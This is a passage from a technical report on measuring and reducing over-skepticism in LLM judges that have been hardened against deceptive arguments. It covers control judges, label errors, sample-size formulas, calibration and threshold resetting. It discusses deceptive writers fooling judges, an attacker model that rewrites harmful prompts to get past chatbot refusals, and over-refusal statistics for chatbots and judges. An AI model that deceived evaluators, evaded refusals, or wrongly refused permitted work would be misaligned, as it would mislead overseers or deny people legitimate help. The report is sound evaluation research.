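Any further training can make a judge lose some mathematical ability or learn a higher base rate of wrong answers. The control judge shows how much of the change comes from such effects. It should start from the same weights as the hardened judge and train on the same number of examples, with the same share of wrong answers, but its wrong answers should be honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' comparison judge came close to this, although it trained on 20,000 fewer examples than the hardened one.

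Suppose the original judge rejects 5% of correct answers, the control judge 7% and the hardened judge 12%. Then the deceptive arguments account for five points of the rise, and the other two come from the additional training or its base rate. If the control judge also rejected 12%, the hardened judge would still be over-skeptical, but removing the deceptive arguments wouldn't fix it. Results can also vary between training runs, as they did for the models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues taught to resist persuasion, so the experimenter should train more than one copy of each judge.

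All three judges need the same instructions, because a developer who rewrote the prompt while hardening the judge could mistake the prompt's effect for that of the training. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten unhardened models judge 600 answers to very hard questions by comparing them with the correct answers, using prompts of different lengths. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the prompt rarely affected that, but detailed prompts lowered their "leniency" by 28.9 percentage points.

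Leniency in that study means the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, which makes it a poor measure of over-skepticism. A judge with ten false acceptances and ten false rejections has a leniency of 50%. If the judge cuts its false acceptances to two, its leniency drops to 17%, even though it still rejects ten correct answers.

Some verdicts also change in response to irrelevant changes in the text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added a neutral note to the text that seven language-model judges saw. In the most affected judges, the note changed about four verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain. When a judge usually repeats its verdicts, even a handful of changes is statistically significant, so the paper counts a change as a bias only if it exceeds a margin, such as five verdicts in 100. A neutral rewrite of each answer would show how many verdicts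 in the four-cell test change only because the wording did.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method with two more safeguards. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Here, that means running the original judge twice. The other is a positive control, which introduces a change known to have an effect and checks that the test detects it. Telling the original judge to be conservative could serve as this control, since that instruction raised false rejections by three points in the multimodal experiment. If the test misses a rise of that size, it can't show that a hardened judge is safe.

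### Choosing ordinary answers

The test questions should come from people who wanted to know the answers, and the answers should come from several people and models that took no part in the hardening. Otherwise, the judge may do well only because it learned the helpful writer's habits during training.

Even an unhardened judge's skill can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B mark two models' answers to the same biology questions. He measured its skill by the hit rate minus the false-rejection rate, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. The judge scored 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. A second judge showed a similar gap, but in mathematics neither judge showed a clear difference between the two models' answers. A test that uses answers from one model,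 or in one subject, could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the same judge's skill on other models or subjects.

The test should include some topics that are missing from the hardening data. If a judge trained on grade-school maths also rejects more correct answers about history or cooking than it did before hardening, its over-skepticism has spread beyond maths. If the increase is confined to maths, the developer could still use the judge for other subjects.

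The test should also include correct answers that sound wrong, such as that Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun. A judge that had learned to reject odd claims would reject this one, but a test with only unsurprising answers would not reveal the problem. Each surprising truth should be paired with a similar false claim, such as the same claim about Mercury, which spins once in 59 days and orbits in 88. Without the false claims, a judge that accepted every surprising claim would get a perfect score.

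Tests of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests use the same approach. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 prompts of 12 types. Each type includes safe prompts that contain alarming words and unsafe prompts for comparison, and labels mark the words likely to cause a refusal. Its predecessor, *XSTest* (2023), shows why results by type matter. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, concentrated in certain types, and Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 safe prompts in one type. An experimenter could likewise label each correct answer with the feature most likely to make a judge doubt it, such as great confidence, an appeal to authority or a surprising conclusion.

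Testers should report results for surprising answers separately, because these answers are rarer in everyday use than in a test built to include them. They should do the same for hard questions, since Gupta and Joshi's review describes a judge whose false rejections were concentrated there.

The test answers should also vary in format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four setups of rule-based maths checkers were given the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of a correct answer and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A hardened judge might similarly reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats if all the correct solutions in its training shared one layout.

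Finally, a judge may give no usable verdict. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by AICET, the research group behind Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs, reports that about 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or missing. Counting these as rejections could make a judge look very skeptical, and dropping them could hide refusals to judge, so the experimenter should report them separately.

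### When the label is wrong

If 3% of the answers marked "correct" are wrong, a perfect judge will reject them and appear to have a 3% false rejection rate. A labeling error rate of 3% is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

It might seem that label errors cancel out when the same items test the judge before and after hardening. They don't, because a better judge catches more of the mislabeled answers. The measured false-rejection rate is

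(1 − e) × true false-rejection rate + e × hit rate,

where e is the share of answers marked correct that are wrong. Suppose e is 3% and hardening really improves the judge, raising its hit rate from 60% to 95% and lowering its true false-rejection rate from 5% to 4.5%. The measured rate rises from 6.7% to 7.2%. The experimenter would report slight over-skepticism in a judge that had improved in both respects.

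Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found many such errors in fifteen popular benchmarks. In one word problem, someone had 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there were, but the answer key gives 2. Of the 300 questions they checked from that benchmark, they corrected the answers to three and removed 27 that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

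To find the errors, they gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the answer key. The same method works for judges. A person who doesn't know which judge rejected which answer can recheck every answer labeled correct that at least one of the three judges rejected. This catches every mislabeled answer whose rejection could be mistaken for a judge's error, as long as the person rechecks them correctly.

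The opposite labeling error, marking a correct answer "wrong", is easier to overlook. If the judge rejects that answer, the test counts the false rejection as a success. Such mislabeling is common when a program assigns the labels. Cacioli had a person check 1,200 verdicts by a program that compared answers with a key. The program's false-match rate was only 1.3%, but its missed-match rate, for correct answers that it marked wrong, was 30.1%. Most of the missed answers used a name that wasn't in the key or were too wordy. Among correct answers, a suspicious judge is also most likely to reject the unusual ones, so someone should also recheck at least a sample of the rejected answers marked "wrong".

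Judges shouldn't supply the labels for their own test. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of their 60 judge setups agreed, and settled the other 47 of the 600 items by hand. This saves a lot of work when comparing judges. But if nearly all the judges wrongly reject the same correct answer, that answer will be labeled "wrong" and the test will count their rejections as correct.

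### How many answers are enough?

A judge that makes no false rejections in a small test may still make many in use. If it wrongly rejects a fraction p of correct answers, the chance that it rejects none in a test of n is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the false-rejection rate. No false rejections in 100 correct answers is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%. In Chang's experiment, GPT-4-Turbo accepted all 50 valid claims, which is compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

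Detecting a rise takes many more answers. Suppose hardening raises false rejections from 5% to 8%, and the experimenter wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If each judge sees different answers, the number of correct answers needed for each is about

7.85 × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,056.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level, and 0.03 is the rise to be detected. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 8,200 answers per judge. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does this calculation and can simulate cases where the two sets of results are linked.

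The test can use far fewer wrong answers, because hardening should affect verdicts on them more. Detecting a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 95% takes about 72 wrong answers per judge. An experimenter who can check 1,000 labels should therefore use most of them for correct answers, although a developer worried about deception would naturally use most of them for wrong ones.

Testing both judges on the same answers usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between answers affect both judges alike. Only the answers on which their verdicts differ count towards the change. Suppose the hardened judge newly rejects 4% of the correct answers and newly accepts 1%. The net rise in false rejections is again three points, but detecting it takes only about 430 correct answers. About 17 of those would be newly rejected and four newly accepted, a split that is unlikely to arise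 by chance. Pairing would save nothing if the two judges' false rejections were unrelated, but a judge and its hardened version are likely to wrongly reject many of the same answers.

Two typical models must differ by about 11 points on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant when each model is scored separately (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Pairing the results, so that the models are compared problem by problem, reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several runs of each model reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because it reduces the randomness in the models' answers, so it should also help when a judge gives different verdicts on the same answer from one day to the next.

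Averaging repeated runs can't replace additional questions, however. Running a judge ten times on 40 answers gives a precise measure only of how it treats those 40. The plain and persuasive versions of one answer also aren't independent of each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired results clustered this way. A simpler method, used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is to resample whole questions, along with all their versions, and see how much the result varies.

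Testing whether a judge has come to distrust persuasive style can take up to about twice as many answers as testing for an overall rise in skepticism of the same size, because it compares the change for persuasive answers with the change for plain ones, and both changes are uncertain.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that hardening did no harm, because the test may have been too small to detect it. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a rise in the rejection rate for correct answers would be acceptable, say two points, and call the judge safe only if the data rule out anything larger. If the hardened judge newly rejects 2% of 430 correct answers and newly accepts another 2%, the upper 95% bound on the rise is about 1.6 points, so the judge would pass.

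### Is the judge overconfident when it rejects?

Many judges also say how confident they are. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. There are three common ways to check this:

- A **reliability diagram** groups verdicts by confidence and plots the share that were right in each group against the group's average confidence. A well-calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence.
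- The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups counting for more.
- The **Brier score** is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied all three measures to unhardened judges, and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score to evaluate models' confidence in factual claims. None of these measures was designed to reveal over-skepticism. Cacioli points out that a model can have a perfect ECE even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as long as its confidence matches its overall accuracy.

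An overall score can also hide overconfident rejections, because a judge usually accepts far more answers than it rejects. In this invented example, a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, each with 90% confidence.

| | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap from 90% confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 900 | 855 | 95% | 5 points too cautious | 0.05 |
| Rejected | 100 | 45 | 45% | 45 points too confident | 0.45 |
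| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | none | 0.09 |

The overall ECE is zero, and the Brier score looks good. Yet someone who trusted the judge's 90% confidence in its rejections would discard 55 correct answers to catch 45 wrong ones. The judge would have scored better on these answers by saying 50% every time. An experimenter should therefore report calibration separately for accepted and rejected answers, before and after hardening.

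If a judge's rejections become less accurate while its confidence in them stays the same, nobody can use that confidence to decide which rejections to recheck. This was already the case with Qwen3-Next-80B in the restaurant experiment.

Calibration also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. In the example, 910 of the 1,000 answers were correct, and the judge had a false-rejection rate of 6% and a hit rate of 50%. Only about 45% of its rejections were therefore right, although its confidence in them was 90%. On a laboratory test where half the answers are wrong, a judge with the same two rates would be right in 89% of its rejections, so the same confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated.

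A developer could adjust the judge's confidence after training, but an adjustment that works on one kind of question may not work on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats this as a separate test, with the adjustment fitted on one task and checked on another. It makes sense to do the same here, fitting the adjustment on one set of ordinary answers and testing it on a different set.

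### From the test to everyday use

A test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers is efficient but unlike everyday use. To predict what will happen in use, the experimenter can combine the two rates from the test with the expected share of wrong answers, w:

share of answers rejected = w × hit rate + (1 − w) × false-rejection rate.

If 5% of the answers a hardened judge sees in use are wrong, and it rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 8% of the correct ones, it will reject 12.1% of all answers. Correct answers will account for 7.6 of those 12.1 percentage points.

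Often nobody knows w. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical formula that estimates it from the judge's own verdicts. In the terms used here, it is

w = (share rejected − false-rejection rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-rejection rate).

If the same judge rejects 13% of everyday answers, then w is (13 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8), or about 6%. Both rates are uncertain, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-rejection rate accepts 30% of a very large set of answers. Getting an interval less than 10 points wide then takes about 200 labeled answers. They also show how to divide the labels between correct and incorrect answers. When the judge accepts most answers, more of the labels should go to correct ones.

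Both calculations assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in use as in the test. They allow for a different share of wrong answers, but not for different kinds of answer. This assumption failed in Fiedler's biology results, where the judge's error rates varied with who wrote the answer. In one of his comparisons, reusing error rates measured on one model's answers made the better model appear worse with high confidence. The problem is greatest for weak judges, because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. Even for the strong judge above, a false-rejection rate of 11% in use instead of 8% would lower the estimate of w from 6% to 2.5%.

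The developer should weight each group of ordinary answers by how often it occurs in actual use. Suppose a judge rejects 2% of correct answers to easy questions and 20% of correct answers to hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it rejects 11% of correct answers, but if 90% of the correct answers in actual use are to easy questions, it rejects 3.8% there. Reweighting can't correct for authors or topics that the test left out, so the developer should also label a random sample of answers from actual use. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the outputs of the model being trained, at the start and end of training, because a judge's errors change as that model improves.

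## Can a judge be hardened without rejecting more correct answers?

A judge can probably be hardened, at least in part, without rejecting more correct answers. When Zeng and colleagues hardened test programs with checks that protected legitimate work, cheating fell sharply and ordinary pass rates barely changed on two of their three sets of tasks. But a judge that learns from examples can go wrong in more ways than a test program. One that has become too strict with all answers needs a different threshold, while one that marks down persuasive writing needs different training data.

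### Resetting the threshold

Take the invented judge that only became more suspicious, with false rejections rising from 10% to 32% while d' stayed the same. If the judge gives scores, the developer can undo the extra false rejections without more training:

1. Collect ordinary answers that played no part in training, and have people confirm which are correct.
2. Have the hardened judge score the correct ones.
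3. Set the threshold so that the judge rejects only 10% of them.
4. Check the new error rates on a second set of ordinary answers.

If hardening only made a judge stricter, resetting it to 10% false rejections also lowers its hit rate from 95% back to 80%. The judge that reached 95% hits with 20% false rejections had also gained sensitivity, so the same reset would lower its hit rate only to 89%.

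The hit rate after a reset is therefore a fair measure of what hardening achieved. The developer should measure it separately for deceptive arguments and honest mistakes, because a judge may have improved only on the kind it trained on. The sample of correct answers used to set the threshold also has to be large enough. With 200 correct answers, a threshold meant to reject 10% could reject from about 6% to 14%. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

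Dong and colleagues found that a few labeled examples can help. They shifted the thresholds of five models by adding a fixed push to their internal activity. Always pushing towards action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they used 50 labeled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, balanced accuracy fell in only one combination and rose in five. A simpler correction, adding a constant to the model's score for one of the possible answers, did no harm in any of the 20 combinations where they could apply it.

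Most combinations didn't change measurably under either correction, so the examples did more to prevent harm than to improve accuracy. The models were also deciding whether to act, and they had not been hardened against arguments. The rule was designed to bring the criterion (c) near zero, which suits a test with equal numbers of each kind of example. A developer who expects 5% of answers to be wrong should usually aim for a higher c.

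### One threshold for two settings

A developer may want to use the same judge in a hostile setting, such as scoring a model that gains by fooling it, and in an everyday setting. Suppose 50% of answers are wrong in the hostile setting and 5% in the everyday one. Suppose also that a false acceptance wastes ten minutes, a false rejection wastes one, and the judge has a d' of 2.49 in both settings. The table shows the minutes lost per 1,000 answers in each setting.

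| Threshold | Hostile setting | Everyday setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the hostile setting | 262 | 363 | 625 |
| Best for the everyday setting | 842 | 144 | 986 |
| Best single compromise | 307 | 246 | 553 |
| A different threshold in each setting | 262 | 144 | 406 |

Even the best single compromise threshold wastes about a third more time than switching between two thresholds. It rejects 24% of correct everyday answers, compared with 7% at the threshold suited to such answers.

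The same conflict appears in the models that Dong and colleagues trained to act more readily. The researchers scored 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark, and the trained models acted more readily in all of them. Balanced accuracy rose in all ten combinations where the model had been too reluctant to act. It fell in 12 of the 13 where the model had already been too ready to act, usually by less than five points but once by nearly ten.

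A judge that switches thresholds needs estimates of how many answers are wrong in the current setting and how much harm each type of error does. These have to come from a source the writer can't influence, because a deceptive writer would claim to be an ordinary customer. Developers often have this information, since they know which program or group of users sent the answer. If the judge has to guess the setting from the text, it may treat persuasive writing as a sign of attack and apply the stricter threshold to honest people who write persuasively.

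### Telling the judge how many answers are wrong

The easiest way to tell a judge what share of the answers are wrong is to put it in the prompt. "About 5% of these answers are wrong" implies an exact shift in the judge's threshold, whereas telling it to be conservative shifts the threshold by an unpredictable amount.

Language models don't seem to make that shift accurately. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. He tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others said 80%. Moving from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text.

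Before post-training, the models multiplied the odds by only about 1.2 to 4. On a logarithmic scale, these shifts were 6% to 51% of the ideal. After post-training, five of the six models overshot, with shifts 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal, while the sixth still shifted too little. In the most extreme case, the odds rose by a factor of about 56,000.

The factor also depended on the wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from about 42,000 to about 270 when the sentence gave the human share first instead of the AI share. Post-trained models overshoot partly because they give more extreme odds in general, about the texts as well as the base rate.

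An overshoot could make a hardened judge accept too many wrong answers instead of rejecting too many correct ones. Suppose a judge starts from a 50% error rate and gives one answer a 99% chance of being wrong. If it is then told that only 5% of answers are wrong, it should lower that chance to 84% and still reject the answer. If its shift in log-odds were 3.9 times the correct size, it would lower the chance to 0.1% and accept the answer.

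Stating the base rate may also affect more than the threshold. After post-training, the size of the shift varied considerably from text to text, which can change how suspicious one text looks relative to another. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the prompt.

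Laubrock tested unhardened models on a task where many did no better than chance, so a competent judge might use a base rate more sensibly. If the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, developers can avoid the problem by correcting them for the base rate outside the model, where wording can't affect the result.

### Repairing a distrust of style

Moving the rejection threshold works badly when a judge rejects one style of writing more often than another. Suppose persuasive and plain answers are equally common, and a judge rejects 32% of persuasive correct answers and 10% of plain ones, while catching 94% of persuasive wrong answers and 76% of plain ones. If the developer raises the threshold until the judge rejects 10% of correct answers overall, it will still reject 16% of the persuasive correct answers but only 4% of the plain ones. It will also catch only 58% of the plain wrong answers.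 Honest persuasive writers therefore still do worse than honest plain ones, and attackers can succeed by writing plainly.

The better remedy is to change the training data so that style no longer predicts the verdict. For example, a training set might contain 500 wrong answers, 400 of them persuasive, and 500 correct answers, 100 of them persuasive. Adding 300 persuasive correct answers would make persuasive answers equally likely to be right or wrong. But four out of five plain answers would still be correct, so the judge could learn to trust plain writing too much. Adding 300 plain wrong answers as well fixes this. The correct and wrong groups then each contain 400 persuasive and 400 plain answers, and half of all the answers are still wrong.

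Kirchner and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a judge on both correct and misleading solutions by the same writer, but they didn't report how often it rejected correct ones. Training on both kinds of example also helped models that had to choose between defending their own answers in conversation and giving them up.

Balanced data from one subject may not protect a judge in another. Laubrock trained a model on 20,000 general conversations and about 2,000 judgments of whether news texts came from a person or an AI. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. With short chat messages, though, it began to rate those written by people as more AI-like than those written by AI. The labels were all correct, but features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chats. Similarly, training a judge on persuasive correct solutions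 to maths problems might not help it assess persuasive correct answers about history, and might even make it worse at assessing them.

The hardening loop has no attacker that makes honest work look bad, and adding one may give developers more varied examples. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used such an attacker in safety training, where the equivalent of a false rejection is refusing a harmless request. The attacker model rewrote 15,000 harmful prompts to get past a chatbot's refusals, and 15,000 harmless prompts to look suspicious while remaining harmless. It succeeded with a harmless prompt if the chatbot refused to answer. One part of the reward penalised the chatbot equally for refusing a harmless prompt and for failing to refuse a harmful one. A second part penalised unsafe replies, so complying with a harmful prompt brought a larger total penalty.

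The next table shows results on two sets of harmless prompts, before and after training. WildJailbreak's prompts resemble attacks, while XSTest's are ordinary requests that contain alarming words.

| Model | Successful harmful attacks (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts refused (WildJailbreak) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% → 6.8% | 0.8% → 0.6% | 6.0% → 6.0% |
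| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3% → 7.5% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 6.4% → 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% → 11.8% | 0.8% → 4.0% | 9.2% → 10.6% |

Attacks became far less successful, while wrongful refusals stayed about the same for one model and rose slightly for the other two. The largest rise, from two to ten refusals out of 250 prompts, is small compared with the gain in safety but still fivefold. Because the original models rarely refused harmless prompts, the experiment tests whether the method prevents over-refusal but can't show whether it would fix a model that already refuses too much.

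The model that scored these results had also supplied the reward during training, which makes the safety figures look better than they should. When GPT-4o scored the same Qwen2.5-7B model instead, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time after training, down from 65.6%, and the refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 9.6%. When GPT-4o scored Llama, refusals still rose on WildJailbreak, from 1.2% to 3.2%, but fell slightly on XSTest.

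Yu and colleagues didn't train a version without the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, so we can't tell how many refusals those prompts prevented, though another of their comparisons gives a hint. The full method stores past successful attacks, including harmless prompts that the chatbot wrongly refused, and trains on them again. Without this store, the Qwen2.5-7B model refused 10.0% of the XSTest prompts and 4.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak ones. That result comes from a single training run, and the store also contains harmful attacks, which might explain the difference.

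Adapting the method to a judge would mean rewarding an attacker for making correct answers look wrong. In maths, a program could confirm that the final answer is still correct, but if the judge assesses the reasoning, a person would have to check that the attacker hadn't added a real mistake.

### Training the judge to compare

A developer can also train a judge only to score correct answers above wrong ones for the same problem. This training doesn't reward the judge for lowering all its scores, so it is less likely to make the judge too skeptical in general. The developer can then set the threshold for accepting an answer separately, using ordinary answers.

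A single threshold can fail because scores for different problems may not be comparable. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer to one problem a 5 and the wrong answer a 3, and gives the correct answer to another problem a 1 and the wrong answer a −1. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. A threshold of 2, for example, accepts the wrong answer to the first problem and rejects the correct answer to the second.

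Keeping the average score for each problem near zero helps, because the scores in both pairs then become 1 and −1. Kirchner and colleagues' training discourages scores far from zero, which has roughly this effect on the problems in the training mix. But everyday problems may still get generally higher or lower scores. Resetting the threshold would then correct a shared offset, but not differences between problems.

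Comparison training is safest when the judge only has to choose the best of several attempts, because that needs no threshold. Kirchner and colleagues used comparison training to harden their judge, but their ranking tests don't show whether a threshold chosen on ordinary answers would have worked.

### Letting a person decide

A judge can also pass doubtful answers to a person instead of rejecting them. This makes sense when a review takes less time than either verdict would waste on average. Suppose a false acceptance wastes 100 minutes, a false rejection wastes ten and a review takes two. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, accepting it wastes 100p minutes on average and rejecting it wastes 10(1 − p). The judge should therefore refer an answer when p is between 2% and 80%, accept it when p is lower and reject it when p is higher.

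The table applies this rule to 1,000 everyday answers, 50 of them wrong, and a judge with a d' of 2.49. It assumes the reviewers make no mistakes. In the last column, the judge's prior is still that half the answers are wrong, as it might be after training on a balanced mixture.

| | Best threshold, no referrals | Referrals, correct base rate | Referrals, judge expects half to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
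| Correct answers rejected | 63 | 1 | 34 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Answers sent to a person | 0 | 215 | 572 |
| Total cost in minutes | about 1,440 | about 700 | about 1,500 |

When the judge uses the correct base rate, referrals halve the total time lost and almost eliminate false rejections, but reviewers spend about seven hours on 215 answers, 183 of which are correct. When the judge's assumed rate of wrong answers is too high, much of the effect is extra work for the reviewers. Referrals still reduce the time lost, which would be about 3,600 minutes without them, but no more than resetting the judge's threshold would. A developer should therefore correct the judge's probabilities before deciding which answers to refer.

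These are calculations, not measurements of a hardened judge, and referrals would probably work less well in practice. They depend on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, but Qwen3-Next-80B was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected restaurant recommendations as when it rightly accepted them. Reviewers can also be fooled. In the short-story experiment, people who heard a dishonest human adviser chose the right answer only 60% of the time. A deceptive argument good enough to make the judge unsure may also persuade the reviewer, so reviewers need some way to check the answer besides reading the argument.
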